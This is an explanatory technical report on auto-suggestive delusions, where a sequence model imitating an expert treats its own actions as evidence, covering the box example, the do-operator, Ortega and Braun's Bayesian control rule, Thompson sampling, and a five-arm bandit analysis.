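# Auto-suggestive delusions: when a sequence model takes its own actions as evidence

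## What goes wrong when a model that predicts an expert begins to act

An auto-suggestive delusion is an error that can arise when a model trained to predict someone else's behaviour starts to choose actions itself. In the training data, an action often reveals what the person knew. A driver who slows down on a road that looks clear may have heard a forecast of ice, and a model trained on many such drivers will learn to connect slow driving with ice and fast driving with its absence. If the model later controls a car and happens to drive fast, it may apply this connection to its own driving and assign a low probability to ice, although it has seen no forecast. A model's "belief" here is the probability it assigns to something, and the belief is a "delusion" when its only basis is an action the model itself produced.

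The problem matters to anyone who builds an acting system out of a predictive one, whether the system steers a car, moves a robot arm or answers questions. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun described it in 2009 and 2010. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) restated it for modern sequence models, using an example with two boxes, a prize and a frog. The example is small enough to work through by hand and shows where the error comes from.

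### From predicting an expert to imitating one

A sequence model assigns probabilities to the next item in a sequence, given the items so far. A language model does this for words or pieces of words. The sequence can also be a record of somebody at work, in which actions alternate with observations. For example, a driver turns the wheel, sees the road swing round, and turns the wheel back. The expert is the agent whose actions are recorded. The model's predictions come from a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every complete combination of actions and observations. We can calculate any conditional probability from this distribution. The probability of x given y, written P(x | y), is the probability of both together divided by the probability of y. Computing it after observing y is called conditioning on y.

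For prediction, conditioning on the past minimizes expected log-loss, a standard penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. It also works when the expert's actions depend on a latent variable θ, which the model does not see, such as the weather forecast, the expert's task, or the expert's intention. As the record grows, the expert's actions reveal θ and the predictions become more precise.

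A model that predicts an expert's actions can be made to act by drawing an action from its predictions and carrying it out. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of chess, where a model that can predict a grandmaster's moves can also play. A trained model used this way is an imitator. The simplest way to build one is behaviour cloning, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as using supervised learning to map observed states to the expert's actions. In its basic form, the engineer collects pairs of a state s and an expert action a, then adjusts a policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each state, to minimise the sum of −log π(a | s) over the pairs.

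Douglas and colleagues argue that the resulting agent is usually less capable than the expert, even when the model predicts as well as its data allow. One of their two reasons is hidden information, which the example with the boxes shows in isolation.

### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. Each arrangement has probability 1/2. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the box that somebody opens, and o what turns out to be inside. The expert knows θ and opens the right box every time. The joint distribution is a product of three factors:

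P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ) is 1/2 for each box. P(a | θ) describes the expert and equals 1 when a = θ and 0 otherwise. P(o | θ, a) describes the boxes and gives the prize probability 1 when a = θ and the frog probability 1 otherwise.

Suppose first that someone watches the expert without knowing θ. Before the expert moves, the watcher can only give each box a probability of 1/2. Then the expert opens box 1. Bayes' rule converts the probability of the action given the arrangement into the probability of the arrangement given the action:

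P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / [P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) + P(a = 1 | θ = 2) P(θ = 2)]

With these numbers, P(prize | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1. The watcher is right to be sure of the prize before seeing into the box, because the expert never misses.

When the model chooses the box, it does not observe θ, so it predicts that the expert would open each box with probability 1/2, and it samples its own action from that prediction. If it samples box 1, it enters a = 1 into its history and computes the next prediction with the same formula as before. The formula does not distinguish the model's actions from the expert's, so it again gives probability 1 to finding the prize. If the model had sampled box 2, it would have assigned the same probability to finding the prize there. But over many rounds, it finds a frog half the time.

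Better training of the usual kind does not help, because the model already describes the expert perfectly. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a stock trader who always profits because a private source reveals whether a share is about to rise or fall. In recordings that leave out the source, the trader either buys and profits or sells and profits. A model trained on these recordings predicts a profit after either action, and it keeps predicting one even while its own trades, made at random, lose half the time. More recordings of the same trader would contain no losses either, and a larger model would only fit the same recordings more closely.

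### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. The graph for the boxes has three arrows. One runs from θ to a, because the expert uses the prize's location to choose a box. The other two run from θ to o and from a to o, because the observation depends on where the prize is and which box somebody opens. This makes θ a confounder, a variable that influences both an action and what is observed afterwards.

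An association between a and o can therefore arise along the arrow from a to o, or backward from a to θ and then down to o. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls the second route a back-door path. The watcher is right to use both routes, since the expert's choice is evidence about θ. The backward route doesn't exist for the imitator, because θ does not directly influence its action. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, draw one graph for the expert and one for the imitator, and only the expert's has an arrow from the latent variable to the action.

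Intervening on a variable, written do(a), means setting it from outside, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rest of the system alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable, and gives the randomised drug trial as an example. Education and health insurance normally affect who takes a drug, so taking it is evidence about both. In the trial, a coin flip decides who takes the drug, so taking it is no longer evidence about either. The imitator's choice of box is also an intervention. More generally, according to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), an agent's action counts as an intervention if the agent's own control signal determines it, independently of whatever normally causes that variable.

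Breaking the arrow from θ to a has a simple counterpart in the algebra, which is to strike out the factor P(a | θ) from the joint distribution:

P(θ, o | do(a)) = P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

For any fixed θ and a, the probabilities of the prize and the frog add up to 1, so summing over o leaves P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ). Ortega and colleagues reach the same result through Bayes' rule. If the imitator picks box 1 with some probability q whatever θ may be, then q stands in every term of the fraction and cancels, and the belief about the boxes stays at 1/2. The prediction for the prize follows:

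P(prize | do(a = 1)) = P(prize | θ = 1, a = 1) P(θ = 1) + P(prize | θ = 2, a = 1) P(θ = 2) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The watcher's calculation has the same form, but its weights are P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1 and P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 0 instead of 1/2 and 1/2, and the delusion comes entirely from those weights.

The difference also shows if one writes out how often each kind of episode occurs.

| Prize is in | Box opened | Found inside | Probability when the expert chooses | Probability when the imitator tosses a coin |
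|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | Prize | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Box 1 | Box 2 | Frog | 0 | 1/4 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | Frog | 0 | 1/4 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | Prize | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Someone with records of the imitator's own play could condition in the ordinary way and would correctly get 1/2. The model goes wrong because it learned its probabilities from the expert's play and applies them to the imitator's. The do-operator computes, from a model of the expert, what happens when an agent that does not know θ takes over.

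The imitator's observations after acting are still ordinary evidence. Suppose it opens box 1 and finds the frog. If it treats the action as an intervention, the probability that the prize is in box 2 correctly becomes 1. If it treats the action as evidence, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, because a frog never appears in the expert's distribution. A trained network would still output some number, but no training example would have shaped it. Ortega and colleagues call a policy interventional if it treats past actions as interventions and past observations as evidence, and conditional if it conditions on its past actions as if the expert had taken them.

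Engineers in control theory and reinforcement learning seldom meet this problem because they keep the agent outside the probabilistic model. They treat an action as an index that selects one distribution from a family, and Ortega and colleagues point out that this automatically gives the interventional answer. A sequence model treats both actions and observations as random symbols in one stream, so the distinction between intervening and observing has to be supplied some other way.

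### A false belief and a missing fact

Treating its choice as an intervention gives the imitator a correct belief but does not help it find the prize. It still opens the wrong box half the time, as often as the deluded imitator, because it lacks a fact that the expert had and cannot infer it.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a case where the missing fact is the only problem. Drones film a highway and record the positions and speeds of cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which human drivers also use when they decide whether to accelerate. In the simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. The human driver always earns a reward of 1, while a policy that reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly earns 0.5 on average, and no other policy that uses only the recorded quantities could do better. Working through the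 equations shows that the reward is 1 exactly when the action differs from a fair coin toss, and only someone who sees the tail light can see the result of the toss.

A false belief does harm when later decisions depend on it. A deluded imitator would bet any amount on the contents of the box it had just opened at random, and would carry the box away without checking them. If it faces the same choice repeatedly, the belief also affects which box it opens next.

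Both problems disappear if the imitator observes θ. It then opens the right box, and P(prize | θ, a) equals P(prize | θ, do(a)). Conditioning on the action could mislead only by shifting the weights on θ, and those weights are fixed once θ is known. In the graph, conditioning on θ blocks the back-door path. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour cloning achieves the expert's performance if the learner observes everything that directly influences the expert's choice and no unobserved common cause links that choice to anything else. In practice, the imitator need not observe θ directly. Ortega and colleagues note that observations are often rich enough to identify the task implicitly, in which case the delusion does little harm.

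### When a delusion arises

The delusion can arise only if a hidden variable shaped the expert's action, the same variable matters to what happens next, and the imitator acted without access to it. In Vuorio and colleagues' example of an icy road, human drivers slow down because of the forecast, the ice changes how a car responds, and the self-driving car has no forecast. Researchers call information that the expert has and the learner lacks, such as this forecast, privileged information.

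We can weaken the conditions one at a time, starting with the expert's infallibility. If the expert opens the right box with probability r, conditioning gives P(prize | a) = r, while intervening still gives 1/2. When r = 0.9, the imitator assigns probability 0.9 to finding the prize when the correct value is 0.5, even though the records now contain plenty of frogs. At r = 1/2 the expert is also guessing, so the action carries no information about θ and both calculations give 1/2. In this example, imitating a better expert therefore produces a larger delusion, which is a problem because people usually want demonstrations from good experts.

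Suppose instead that the expert chooses a box only because it likes the colour, which has nothing to do with where the prize is. The imitator might infer the wrong favourite colour from its own choice, but this would not make its prediction about the prize any worse. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues show that in the highway example, cloning from positions and speeds would be enough if the tail light affected the driver's action but had no direct effect on the reward.

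It is harder to say how common the combination is in real data. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) states that in many real domains, hidden variables that nobody can log influence the demonstrations. That doesn't establish how common the combination is, because hidden variables differ in what they affect. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on learning from such data, separates variables the expert knows from variables that disturb the expert's actions without the expert's knowledge. It also separates variables that change how the environment responds from those that don't. A random disturbance that affects the expert's actions but not the environment's response is a nuisance for the learner, but it doesn't give the imitator false evidence about the environment.

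The size of the delusion also depends on how much other evidence the model has about θ. Vuorio and colleagues expect it to be large when most of the information about θ comes from the expert's decisions, as with a deterministic expert in a noisy environment, and small when the environment's responses reveal θ quickly.

Two related failures of imitation have different causes. An imitator's small mistakes can add up and carry it into situations the expert never visited, and Vuorio and colleagues stress that this happens even without a latent variable. In causal confusion, the records contain everything the expert used, but the model relies on a feature that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

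### Why the answer depends on the causal graph

Striking out P(a | θ) was right because the prize was already in its box before anyone chose. Ortega and colleagues point out that the answer changes with a different causal order. If both boxes were empty until somebody picked one, and a mechanism then dropped the prize into that box, the arrow would run from a to θ. An intervention on a removes only arrows that point into a, so this arrow would stay, and P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1. An imitator that picked a box by tossing a coin would then be right to be certain that the prize was in it.

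The records of the expert could be identical under the two arrangements. In both, the expert opens box 1 in half of the episodes and box 2 in the other half, and always finds the prize. The joint distribution over θ, a and o is the same, and so is every conditional probability computed from it. But an imitator that chooses at random gets the prize with probability 1/2 in one arrangement and 1 in the other.

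This is an instance of a general principle in Pearl's account. A joint distribution does not determine how it would change if somebody altered the conditions, and every causal conclusion rests on a causal assumption that observational data cannot test. Pearl argues that, for the same reason, no purely statistical method can detect or correct confounding. Even a model that has learned the expert's records perfectly therefore lacks the information to work out the consequences of its own choices. Somebody has to supply the causal graph or let the imitator open some boxes and observe whether there is a frog inside.

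## The Bayesian control rule, 2009 to 2010

Ortega and Braun came to the problem from adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with controlling systems whose behaviour is partly unknown. Aiming a cannon in known weather or planning a route through a mapped maze is much easier than designing a controller for an unmapped maze or for a robot that will explore Mars. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, proposed a general rule for these harder cases. They developed it at length in a 2010 journal article, *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*. Their first attempt at a derivation produces a controller that takes its own actions as evidence, and the rule corrects that mistake.

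### One controller for each possible environment

The designer has a list of possible environments and a prior probability P(θ) for each, where the latent variable θ identifies the real one. For each environment, the designer also has a tailored controller, called an expert, which predicts that environment correctly and acts in it as the designer wants. The task is to combine the experts into a single controller that behaves as much as possible like the expert for the real environment, whichever one that is.

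An older answer is the Bayes-optimal controller. The designer averages the possible environments into one and, before the interaction begins, works out the policy with the highest expected utility in it. But the time needed to search for this policy directly grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the problem is intractable even for some toy examples. Ortega and Braun wanted a rule that uses the experts the designer already has.

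### Measuring the deviation from the expert

They measure success by relative entropy. Let h be the history so far, P(a | θ, h) the probability that the expert for θ takes action a next, and R(a | h) the probability that the combined controller takes it. The relative entropy is

Σ_a P(a | θ, h) × log₂ [P(a | θ, h) / R(a | h)]

where Σ_a means adding up over all actions. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. It equals the average number of extra bits it takes to record the expert's actions with a code designed for R. The same formula applies to observations. The full criterion averages over histories, adds up the time steps and averages over the environments with weights P(θ). The best combined controller is the R that makes this total smallest.

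The naive version weights each history by P(h | θ), the probability that the expert and its environment would produce it. Minimising it takes three steps. The logarithm of the ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and only one of them contains R. For the actions at a given time step, this leaves the following quantity to minimise:

− Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_h P(h | θ) Σ_a P(a | θ, h) log₂ R(a | h)

Bayes' rule lets us replace P(θ) P(h | θ) with P(h) P(θ | h), and we can then add up over θ:

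− Σ_h P(h) Σ_a P(a | h) log₂ R(a | h), where P(a | h) = Σ_θ P(a | θ, h) P(θ | h)

For each history, the inner sum is smallest when R(a | h) = P(a | h). The solution is therefore a Bayesian mixture, which averages the experts, weighting each by the posterior probability of its environment.

For someone who only watches, this is the standard and correct solution. The trouble lies in the weights. After two steps they are

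P(θ | a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × P(a₂ | θ, a₁, o₁) × P(o₂ | θ, a₁, o₁, a₂)

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every θ". The second and fourth factors count each action as evidence about the environment, because the criterion averaged over histories that an expert produced. In use, the mixture produces the actions itself, so it follows a conditional policy.

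Ortega and Braun simulated the result in 2009 with two environments. In environment 0, each observation is 0 with probability 0.6 whatever the controller does, and the expert chooses action 0 with probability 0.9. In environment 1, these probabilities are reversed. They made environment 0 the real one and gave both the same prior probability. In some runs the mixture settled on the right expert, and in others it settled on the wrong one and stayed about 2.65 bits per step away from the right one. The mixture can settle on the wrong expert because taking action 1 multiplies the odds in favour of environment 1 by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while an observation changes the odds only by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A few early actions can therefore outweigh the real evidence from many observations.

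### The statistician who simulates her own data

Ortega and Braun explain the mistake with the example of a statistician who models a series of numbers that depends on an unknown parameter θ. She observes the first number, x₁, and computes her posterior P(θ | x₁). Then she simulates the next number, x₂, by drawing it from her predictions. She would never use x₂ to update her beliefs about θ, because she generated it from those beliefs and it gives her no new information about θ.

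It might seem that she can simply leave x₂ out of her data. But suppose the source of the series is waiting for x₂ and produces x₃ partly in response to it. She now has a real observation that she can't interpret without x₂. Her new posterior should be

P(θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(x₃ | θ, x₁, x₂)

up to normalisation. Here x₂ appears as a circumstance that affects x₃. Ordinary conditioning on all three numbers would add a factor P(x₂ | θ, x₁), which treats x₂ as evidence about θ as well.

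To derive the shorter formula from a proper probability model, she has to change the model by replacing P(x₂ | θ, x₁) with a distribution that gives her chosen value probability 1 under every θ. This replacement is the intervention do(x₂). The chosen value then carries −log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information, so it cannot favour one θ over another.

### Treating past actions as interventions

The corrected criterion has the same form as the naive one, but it treats past actions as interventions. The probability of a history given θ now contains only the probabilities of the observations, because the actions in it are fixed. The three steps of the minimisation go through as before, and the use of Bayes' rule in the second step now gives different weights:

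P(θ | do(a₁), o₁, do(a₂), o₂) ∝ P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × P(o₂ | θ, a₁, o₁, a₂)

The likelihoods of the past actions have gone. The controller chooses its next action with probability

P(a₃ | do(a₁), o₁, do(a₂), o₂) = Σ_θ P(a₃ | θ, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) × P(θ | do(a₁), o₁, do(a₂), o₂)

Ortega and Braun call this the Bayesian control rule. It is an interventional policy whose weights change only when an observation arrives. In the 2009 simulation, it settled on the right expert every time.

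Past actions still appear to the right of the bar, because each hypothesis predicts different observations after different actions. The controller learns from the effects of its actions, sometimes more than a spectator could. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, give the example of a device with a green and a red bulb. Either green influences red or red influences green, and each hypothesis starts at probability 1/2. Under both, each bulb is on half the time, and when the influencing bulb is on, the other is on with probability 3/4. Seeing both bulbs on therefore tells a spectator nothing about the direction, but someone who switches the green bulb on and then sees the red one on should raise the probability that green influences red to (3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5.

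Ortega and Braun built the treatment of actions as interventions into the criterion they minimised, so the minimisation does not by itself prove that a controller should treat its actions that way. The case for doing so rests on the statistician's reasoning. The derivation shows that, once we accept this treatment, the best way to combine the experts is to calculate probabilities as usual, with do(a) in place of a.

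### Why control theory had managed without interventions

Ortega and Braun raise the objection to their own argument that virtually every method in adaptive control conditions on actions and ignores causality, yet works. They reply that in the usual setup the designer chooses a single policy π, which gives π probability 1. Conditioning on a certain event changes nothing, so P(outcome | π) equals P(outcome | do(π)).

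The same holds for single actions that serve only as indices, as in the case Ortega and colleagues describe, because the model then has no factor P(a | θ) to multiply by. Ortega and Braun include this factor deliberately. Their designer does not know which expert to follow, and so gives the actions probabilities that depend on θ.

### Drawing a hypothesis and acting on it

A controller can follow the rule without computing the sum over θ. It draws one value of θ from the posterior, then draws an action from the expert's policy for that θ. Averaged over the draws of θ, each action has the same probability as under the full formula.

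This procedure is Thompson sampling. In 1933 Thompson asked how to find the better of two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He suggested that if the current probability that the first drug is better were 0.7, it should go to 70 per cent of the next patients and the other to 30 per cent. A drug that has done badly by chance then keeps getting trials, and if it really is worse, its share shrinks. Researchers had mostly studied the method as a heuristic for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Ortega and Braun argue that it follows from probability theory and causal calculus whenever a designer is uncertain which policy is best.

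In the journal paper, they compared the rule with other learning methods in two simulations. In one, a controller chose repeatedly among ten levers that paid out with unknown probabilities. Over 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps, the rule ended up performing about as well as Gittins indices, a method for computing the best choices in problems of this kind, but did clearly worse in the early steps. The Gittins indices took several hours to compute beforehand, while the rule needed no preparation. The other simulation used a small grid with one-way barriers that could trap a controller in a poor routine. The rule reached an average reward of 0.358, against 0.306 for the best of three settings of R-learning, a reinforcement learning algorithm. That comparison is based on ten runs of each. Neither simulation included the naive mixture, so the results support Thompson sampling as a way to learn but provide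 little evidence about delusions.

### When the rule finds the right expert

In *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, Ortega and Braun (2010) proved that the combined controller's action probabilities approach those of the right expert. The proof covers a finite list of environments and assumes boundedness and consistency.

Let θ₀ be the real environment. For every other θ, the proof tracks the evidence that accumulates against it:

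d(θ) = sum over all steps of ln [P(o | θ₀, h, a) / P(o | θ, h, a)]

The posterior probability of θ is at most P(θ)/P(θ₀) × e^(−d(θ)), so it goes to zero if d(θ) grows without limit. But the growth of d(θ) depends on which expert is acting, and the rule switches between experts at random. A wrong hypothesis may predict badly while one expert acts and perfectly while another does.

Boundedness limits this. It requires that, whichever expert acts during any set of time steps, the evidence accumulated over those steps stays within a fixed distance of its expected value. This must hold with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, though a higher probability may need a larger distance. The posterior probability of θ₀ therefore stays above a positive lower bound, so the right expert always has some chance of acting. In their 2013 paper, Ortega and Braun say that, roughly, the assumption ensures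 that the controller can recover from any initial mistakes.

Consistency deals with hypotheses that experience may never separate. Suppose two hypotheses make the same predictions about region A of the environment but different predictions about region B, and their experts both stay in region A but behave differently there. A controller that follows either of them never sees region B, so it may never find out which expert is right. Consistency rules out such pairs of hypotheses. If a hypothesis makes the same predictions as θ₀ whenever the expert for θ₀ is acting, its own expert must in the long run act the same way. Ortega and Braun liken this to the sure-thing principle in decision theory, under which a choice should not depend on cases where the options have the same result. Both experts avoid region B, so different predictions about it give them no reason to act differently in region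 A.

Taken literally, boundedness is very restrictive. If the observations are independent random draws, like coin tosses, the gap between the accumulated evidence and its expected value grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps and eventually exceeds any fixed bound. The observations in the 2009 simulation are of this kind, yet the rule converges. The assumption is therefore sufficient for convergence, as the convergence paper states, but it is not necessary, although a summary in the journal paper says it is.

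### What the rule gives up

Ortega and Braun concede that the rule is demanding to apply, because the designer has to supply a list of environments, a prior over them and an expert for each one. Computing the experts can be intractable, and so can computing the posterior. The list is even harder to supply when a sequence model is trained on recordings, because the recordings don't include a list of the values that θ can take.

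The rule can also be far slower than a Bayes-optimal controller. In their example there are two actions, A and B, and two possible environments. In one environment, choosing A k times in a row leads to a reward, and any B sends the controller back to the start. In the other, A and B swap roles. The expert for the first environment always chooses A, and the expert for the second always chooses B. Until the controller receives a reward, the posterior stays at 1/2, so the rule chooses A or B with equal probability at every step. An unbroken run of k correct actions then takes about 2^k steps. A Bayes-optimal controller repeats one action for k steps, and whether it receives a reward identifies the environment. With k = 20, the optimal controller needs 20 steps and the rule needs about a million.

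The naive mixture takes its first action as proof that the corresponding environment is real, so it repeats that action. Half the time this brings the reward after k steps, and otherwise the reward never comes. A delusion can thus produce persistence that happens to be useful. The interventional policy holds the correct belief throughout but does badly because it draws a new hypothesis at every step and never tests one for long enough.

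Ortega and Braun suggest that the controller could keep the same hypothesis for several steps before drawing again. They also show that this can fail if the environment changes. If the required run grows with time t as 10√t, a Bayes-optimal controller still converges within 100 steps, but in most cases the Bayesian control rule never does. The convergence theorem does not apply because boundedness does not hold in that environment.

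### Thompson sampling in general environments

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved a much more general theorem, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, for an agent that keeps each hypothesis for longer. The agent draws an environment from the posterior, follows the optimal policy for it over one "effective horizon", and then draws again. It values future rewards less than present ones, and the effective horizon is the number of steps that contains nearly all of the remaining weight. If the horizon is at least k steps, this agent solves the problem with A and B within two draws, because a failed run of k steps eliminates the wrong hypothesis.

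The list of environments may be countably infinite, but it must include the real one. The environments may depend on the entire past and be only partly observable. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value, both counted from the current moment onward, goes to zero. They need neither of the 2010 assumptions, which they call "arguably quite strong". Their experts maximise a stated reward, whereas Ortega and Braun let an expert follow any behaviour the designer wants. Leike and colleagues also treat actions as inputs to the environment, so the posterior never contains the likelihoods of past actions.

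This agent does better than a Bayes-optimal one in one respect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites a proof by Orseau that Bayes-optimal agents can fail to approach the best achievable value in some computable environments. Leike and colleagues attribute this to too little exploration, so the agent keeps the bias of its prior.

But exploration can reduce total reward. In another of their examples, one lever always gives a reward of 1 − ε, exactly one of n other levers gives 1, and the rest give nothing. For small ε, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe lever and gives up εn over n steps. Thompson sampling searches for the lever that gives 1 and gives up about n/2. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the losses are 1 and about 50.

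The theorem also does not protect an agent from mistakes it cannot undo. Leike and colleagues show that, with suitable discounting, the agent's average loss per step goes to zero if the environment always allows it to recover. Without that condition, the agent may fall into a trap where every action is equally bad, and it then counts as optimal because it has no better action to take. An agent guaranteed to approach the best achievable value in every environment on the list even has to try all the traps, since any of them might lead to a large reward.

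## Why the model repeats its first guess

When an imitator chooses many times, each choice depends on the beliefs it drew from its earlier choices, so a delusion can turn an arbitrary first action into a habit. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a multi-armed bandit, a problem like the one with ten levers (called arms) in Ortega and Braun's simulation.

### A bandit with five arms

One of the five arms is the best throughout. Let θ be its number. At the start, each arm has probability 1/5 of being the best. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and every other arm with probability 0.25. The expert knows θ, but in each round it pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.1.

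The imitator knows all of these probabilities but not θ. In each round it predicts the expert's next pull by averaging over the five possible values of θ, using its current beliefs as weights, and draws its own pull from that prediction. Then it sees whether the arm paid out and updates its beliefs. If h is the history before the round, a conditional policy updates by

P(θ | h, a, o) ∝ P(θ | h) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

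An interventional policy leaves out the middle factor, as in the Bayesian control rule. Under either policy, the belief at the end of one round is the starting point for the next. Ortega and colleagues write the interventional rule in a more general form that lets θ change from round to round, which adds a factor for the probability of the new θ given everything before it.

Suppose the imitator happens to pull arm 3 first and wins nothing. The weights for the two rules are as follows.

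| Hypothesis | Prior | Expert pulls arm 3 | Arm 3 pays nothing | Weight when conditioning | Weight when intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 is best | 1/5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| One particular other arm is best | 1/5 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

There are four other arms, so conditioning gives arm 3 a probability of 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 1/3. Intervening gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 1/13. Both start from 1/5 and use the same disappointing result, but conditioning raises the belief in arm 3 while intervening lowers it. The imitator pulls arm 3 again in the next round with probability 0.27 under the conditional policy and 0.14 under the interventional one.

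For longer histories, we can track the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any one of the other arms, is the best. A payout multiplies these odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a failure divides them by 3. A conditional policy also multiplies them by 0.6/0.1 = 6 for the pull itself, so a win multiplies the odds by 18 in total and a loss by 2. Under the conditional policy, every pull of an arm therefore strengthens the belief that it is the best, whatever the result.

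Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each policy, with the best arm labelled arm 1. In one conditional run, the imitator pulled arm 3, then arm 4, then arm 3 for the remaining eighteen rounds, although arm 3 paid out only 5 times in 19 pulls. Its first five rounds were a win on arm 3, a loss on arm 4 and three losses on arm 3. By the factors above, arm 3 has weight 18 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144, arm 4 has weight 2 and each remaining arm has weight 1, so the imitator gives arm 3 a probability of 144/149, or about 0.97. After the same five rounds, an interventional policy would give arm 3 a probability of 1/31, or about 0.03.

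A second conditional run settled mostly on arm 2, pulling it in fourteen of twenty rounds. The third alternated between arms 2 and 1 for five rounds and then stayed with arm 1, the right one. The three interventional runs tried more arms early on, and over the last five rounds of each, they pulled arm 1 fourteen times out of fifteen. These six short runs illustrate the difference between the policies but are too few to show how often each policy fails.

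### Playing the expert for an arm drawn at random

If the payouts carried no information, an imitator following the conditional policy would draw each pull from the probability of the expert's next pull given the pulls so far. This is the ordinary way to sample from a sequence model, so the result would be a typical record of an expert at work. In a typical record, the expert favours one arm from beginning to end, and across records each arm is the favourite a fifth of the time. The imitator would therefore behave exactly like an expert whose favourite arm was drawn at random before the first round, and that favourite would be the best arm in one case out of five.

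This explains the repetition without assuming any flaw in the model. An expert who knows θ acts consistently, so a good imitation of the expert does too, but the imitator's consistency comes from its own first few pulls instead of from θ. Thompson sampling also draws a hypothesis and acts on it, but it then draws a new one from beliefs updated only on the payouts.

Real payouts provide information that moves the imitator's guess back towards the truth. Whether this is enough to correct a wrong guess depends on how strong that information is compared with the apparent evidence from the imitator's own actions.

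### How reliable the feedback has to be

For this kind of bandit, one can derive a condition under which a wrong belief keeps growing. The derivation is original to this report, not taken from Ortega and colleagues. Suppose there are K arms, and the expert misses the best arm with probability e, in which case it picks one of the others at random. The feedback is misleading with probability d, so the best arm gives a reward with probability 1 − d and every other arm with probability d. In the example above, K = 5, e = 0.4 and d = 0.25.

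Suppose the imitator is almost certain that a wrong arm, w, is the best, when the best arm is b. It acts as the expert for w would, pulling w with probability 1 − e and each other arm, including b, with probability e/(K − 1). We track the log-odds of w against b. If they rise on average from one round to the next, the false belief reinforces itself.

The imitator's own actions push it up. Write r = (1 − e)(K − 1)/e for the factor by which the expert prefers the best arm to any other single arm. A pull of w adds ln r, a pull of b subtracts ln r, and any other pull changes nothing. The average change per round is

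(1 − e − e/(K − 1)) × ln r

The feedback pushes the other way. Only pulls of w and b can distinguish the two hypotheses. After either of them, the result favours b with probability 1 − d and w with probability d, and in both cases it moves the logarithm by ln s, where s = (1 − d)/d. The average reduction per round is

(1 − e + e/(K − 1)) × (1 − 2d) × ln s

The false belief keeps growing if the first quantity is larger than the second. In the example, the first is 0.5 × ln 6, or about 0.90, and the second is 0.7 × 0.5 × ln 3, or about 0.38. The logarithm therefore rises by about 0.51 per round, which typically multiplies the odds of the wrong arm by about 1.7. The other wrong arms cannot stop this growth, because the feedback supports them less than it supports b.

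The condition has a simpler form. Dividing both sides by (1 − e + e/(K − 1)) turns the left side into (r − 1)/(r + 1) × ln r and the right side into (s − 1)/(s + 1) × ln s. These are the same function of r and of s, and the function increases for values above 1. So if the expert does better than chance and the feedback is right more often than wrong, the false belief grows exactly when

r > s

A failed pull multiplies the odds of the pulled arm by r/s, so the condition holds exactly when a failure makes the imitator more confident in that arm. With K = 5 and e = 0.4, r is 6 and d has the following effect.

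| Probability of misleading feedback, d | Evidence from one result, s | Effect of a failed pull on the odds | Push from actions | Push from feedback | Settled belief in a wrong arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | × 0.32 | 0.90 | 1.85 | dissolves |
| 0.10 | 9 | × 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.23 | dissolves |
| 1/7 (about 0.14) | 6 | × 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | balances |
| 0.25 | 3 | × 2 | 0.90 | 0.38 | grows |
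| 0.40 | 1.5 | × 4 | 0.90 | 0.06 | grows |

Below d = 1/7, the delusion is temporary. The imitator may favour a wrong arm for a while, but only the correct belief can last, because both the actions and the feedback support it. Above 1/7, the imitator can settle permanently on any of the five arms, and early luck strongly influences which one. The condition describes the average movement of a settled belief, so a chance streak can still dislodge a wrong belief soon after it forms. This becomes less likely as the odds favouring that belief grow.

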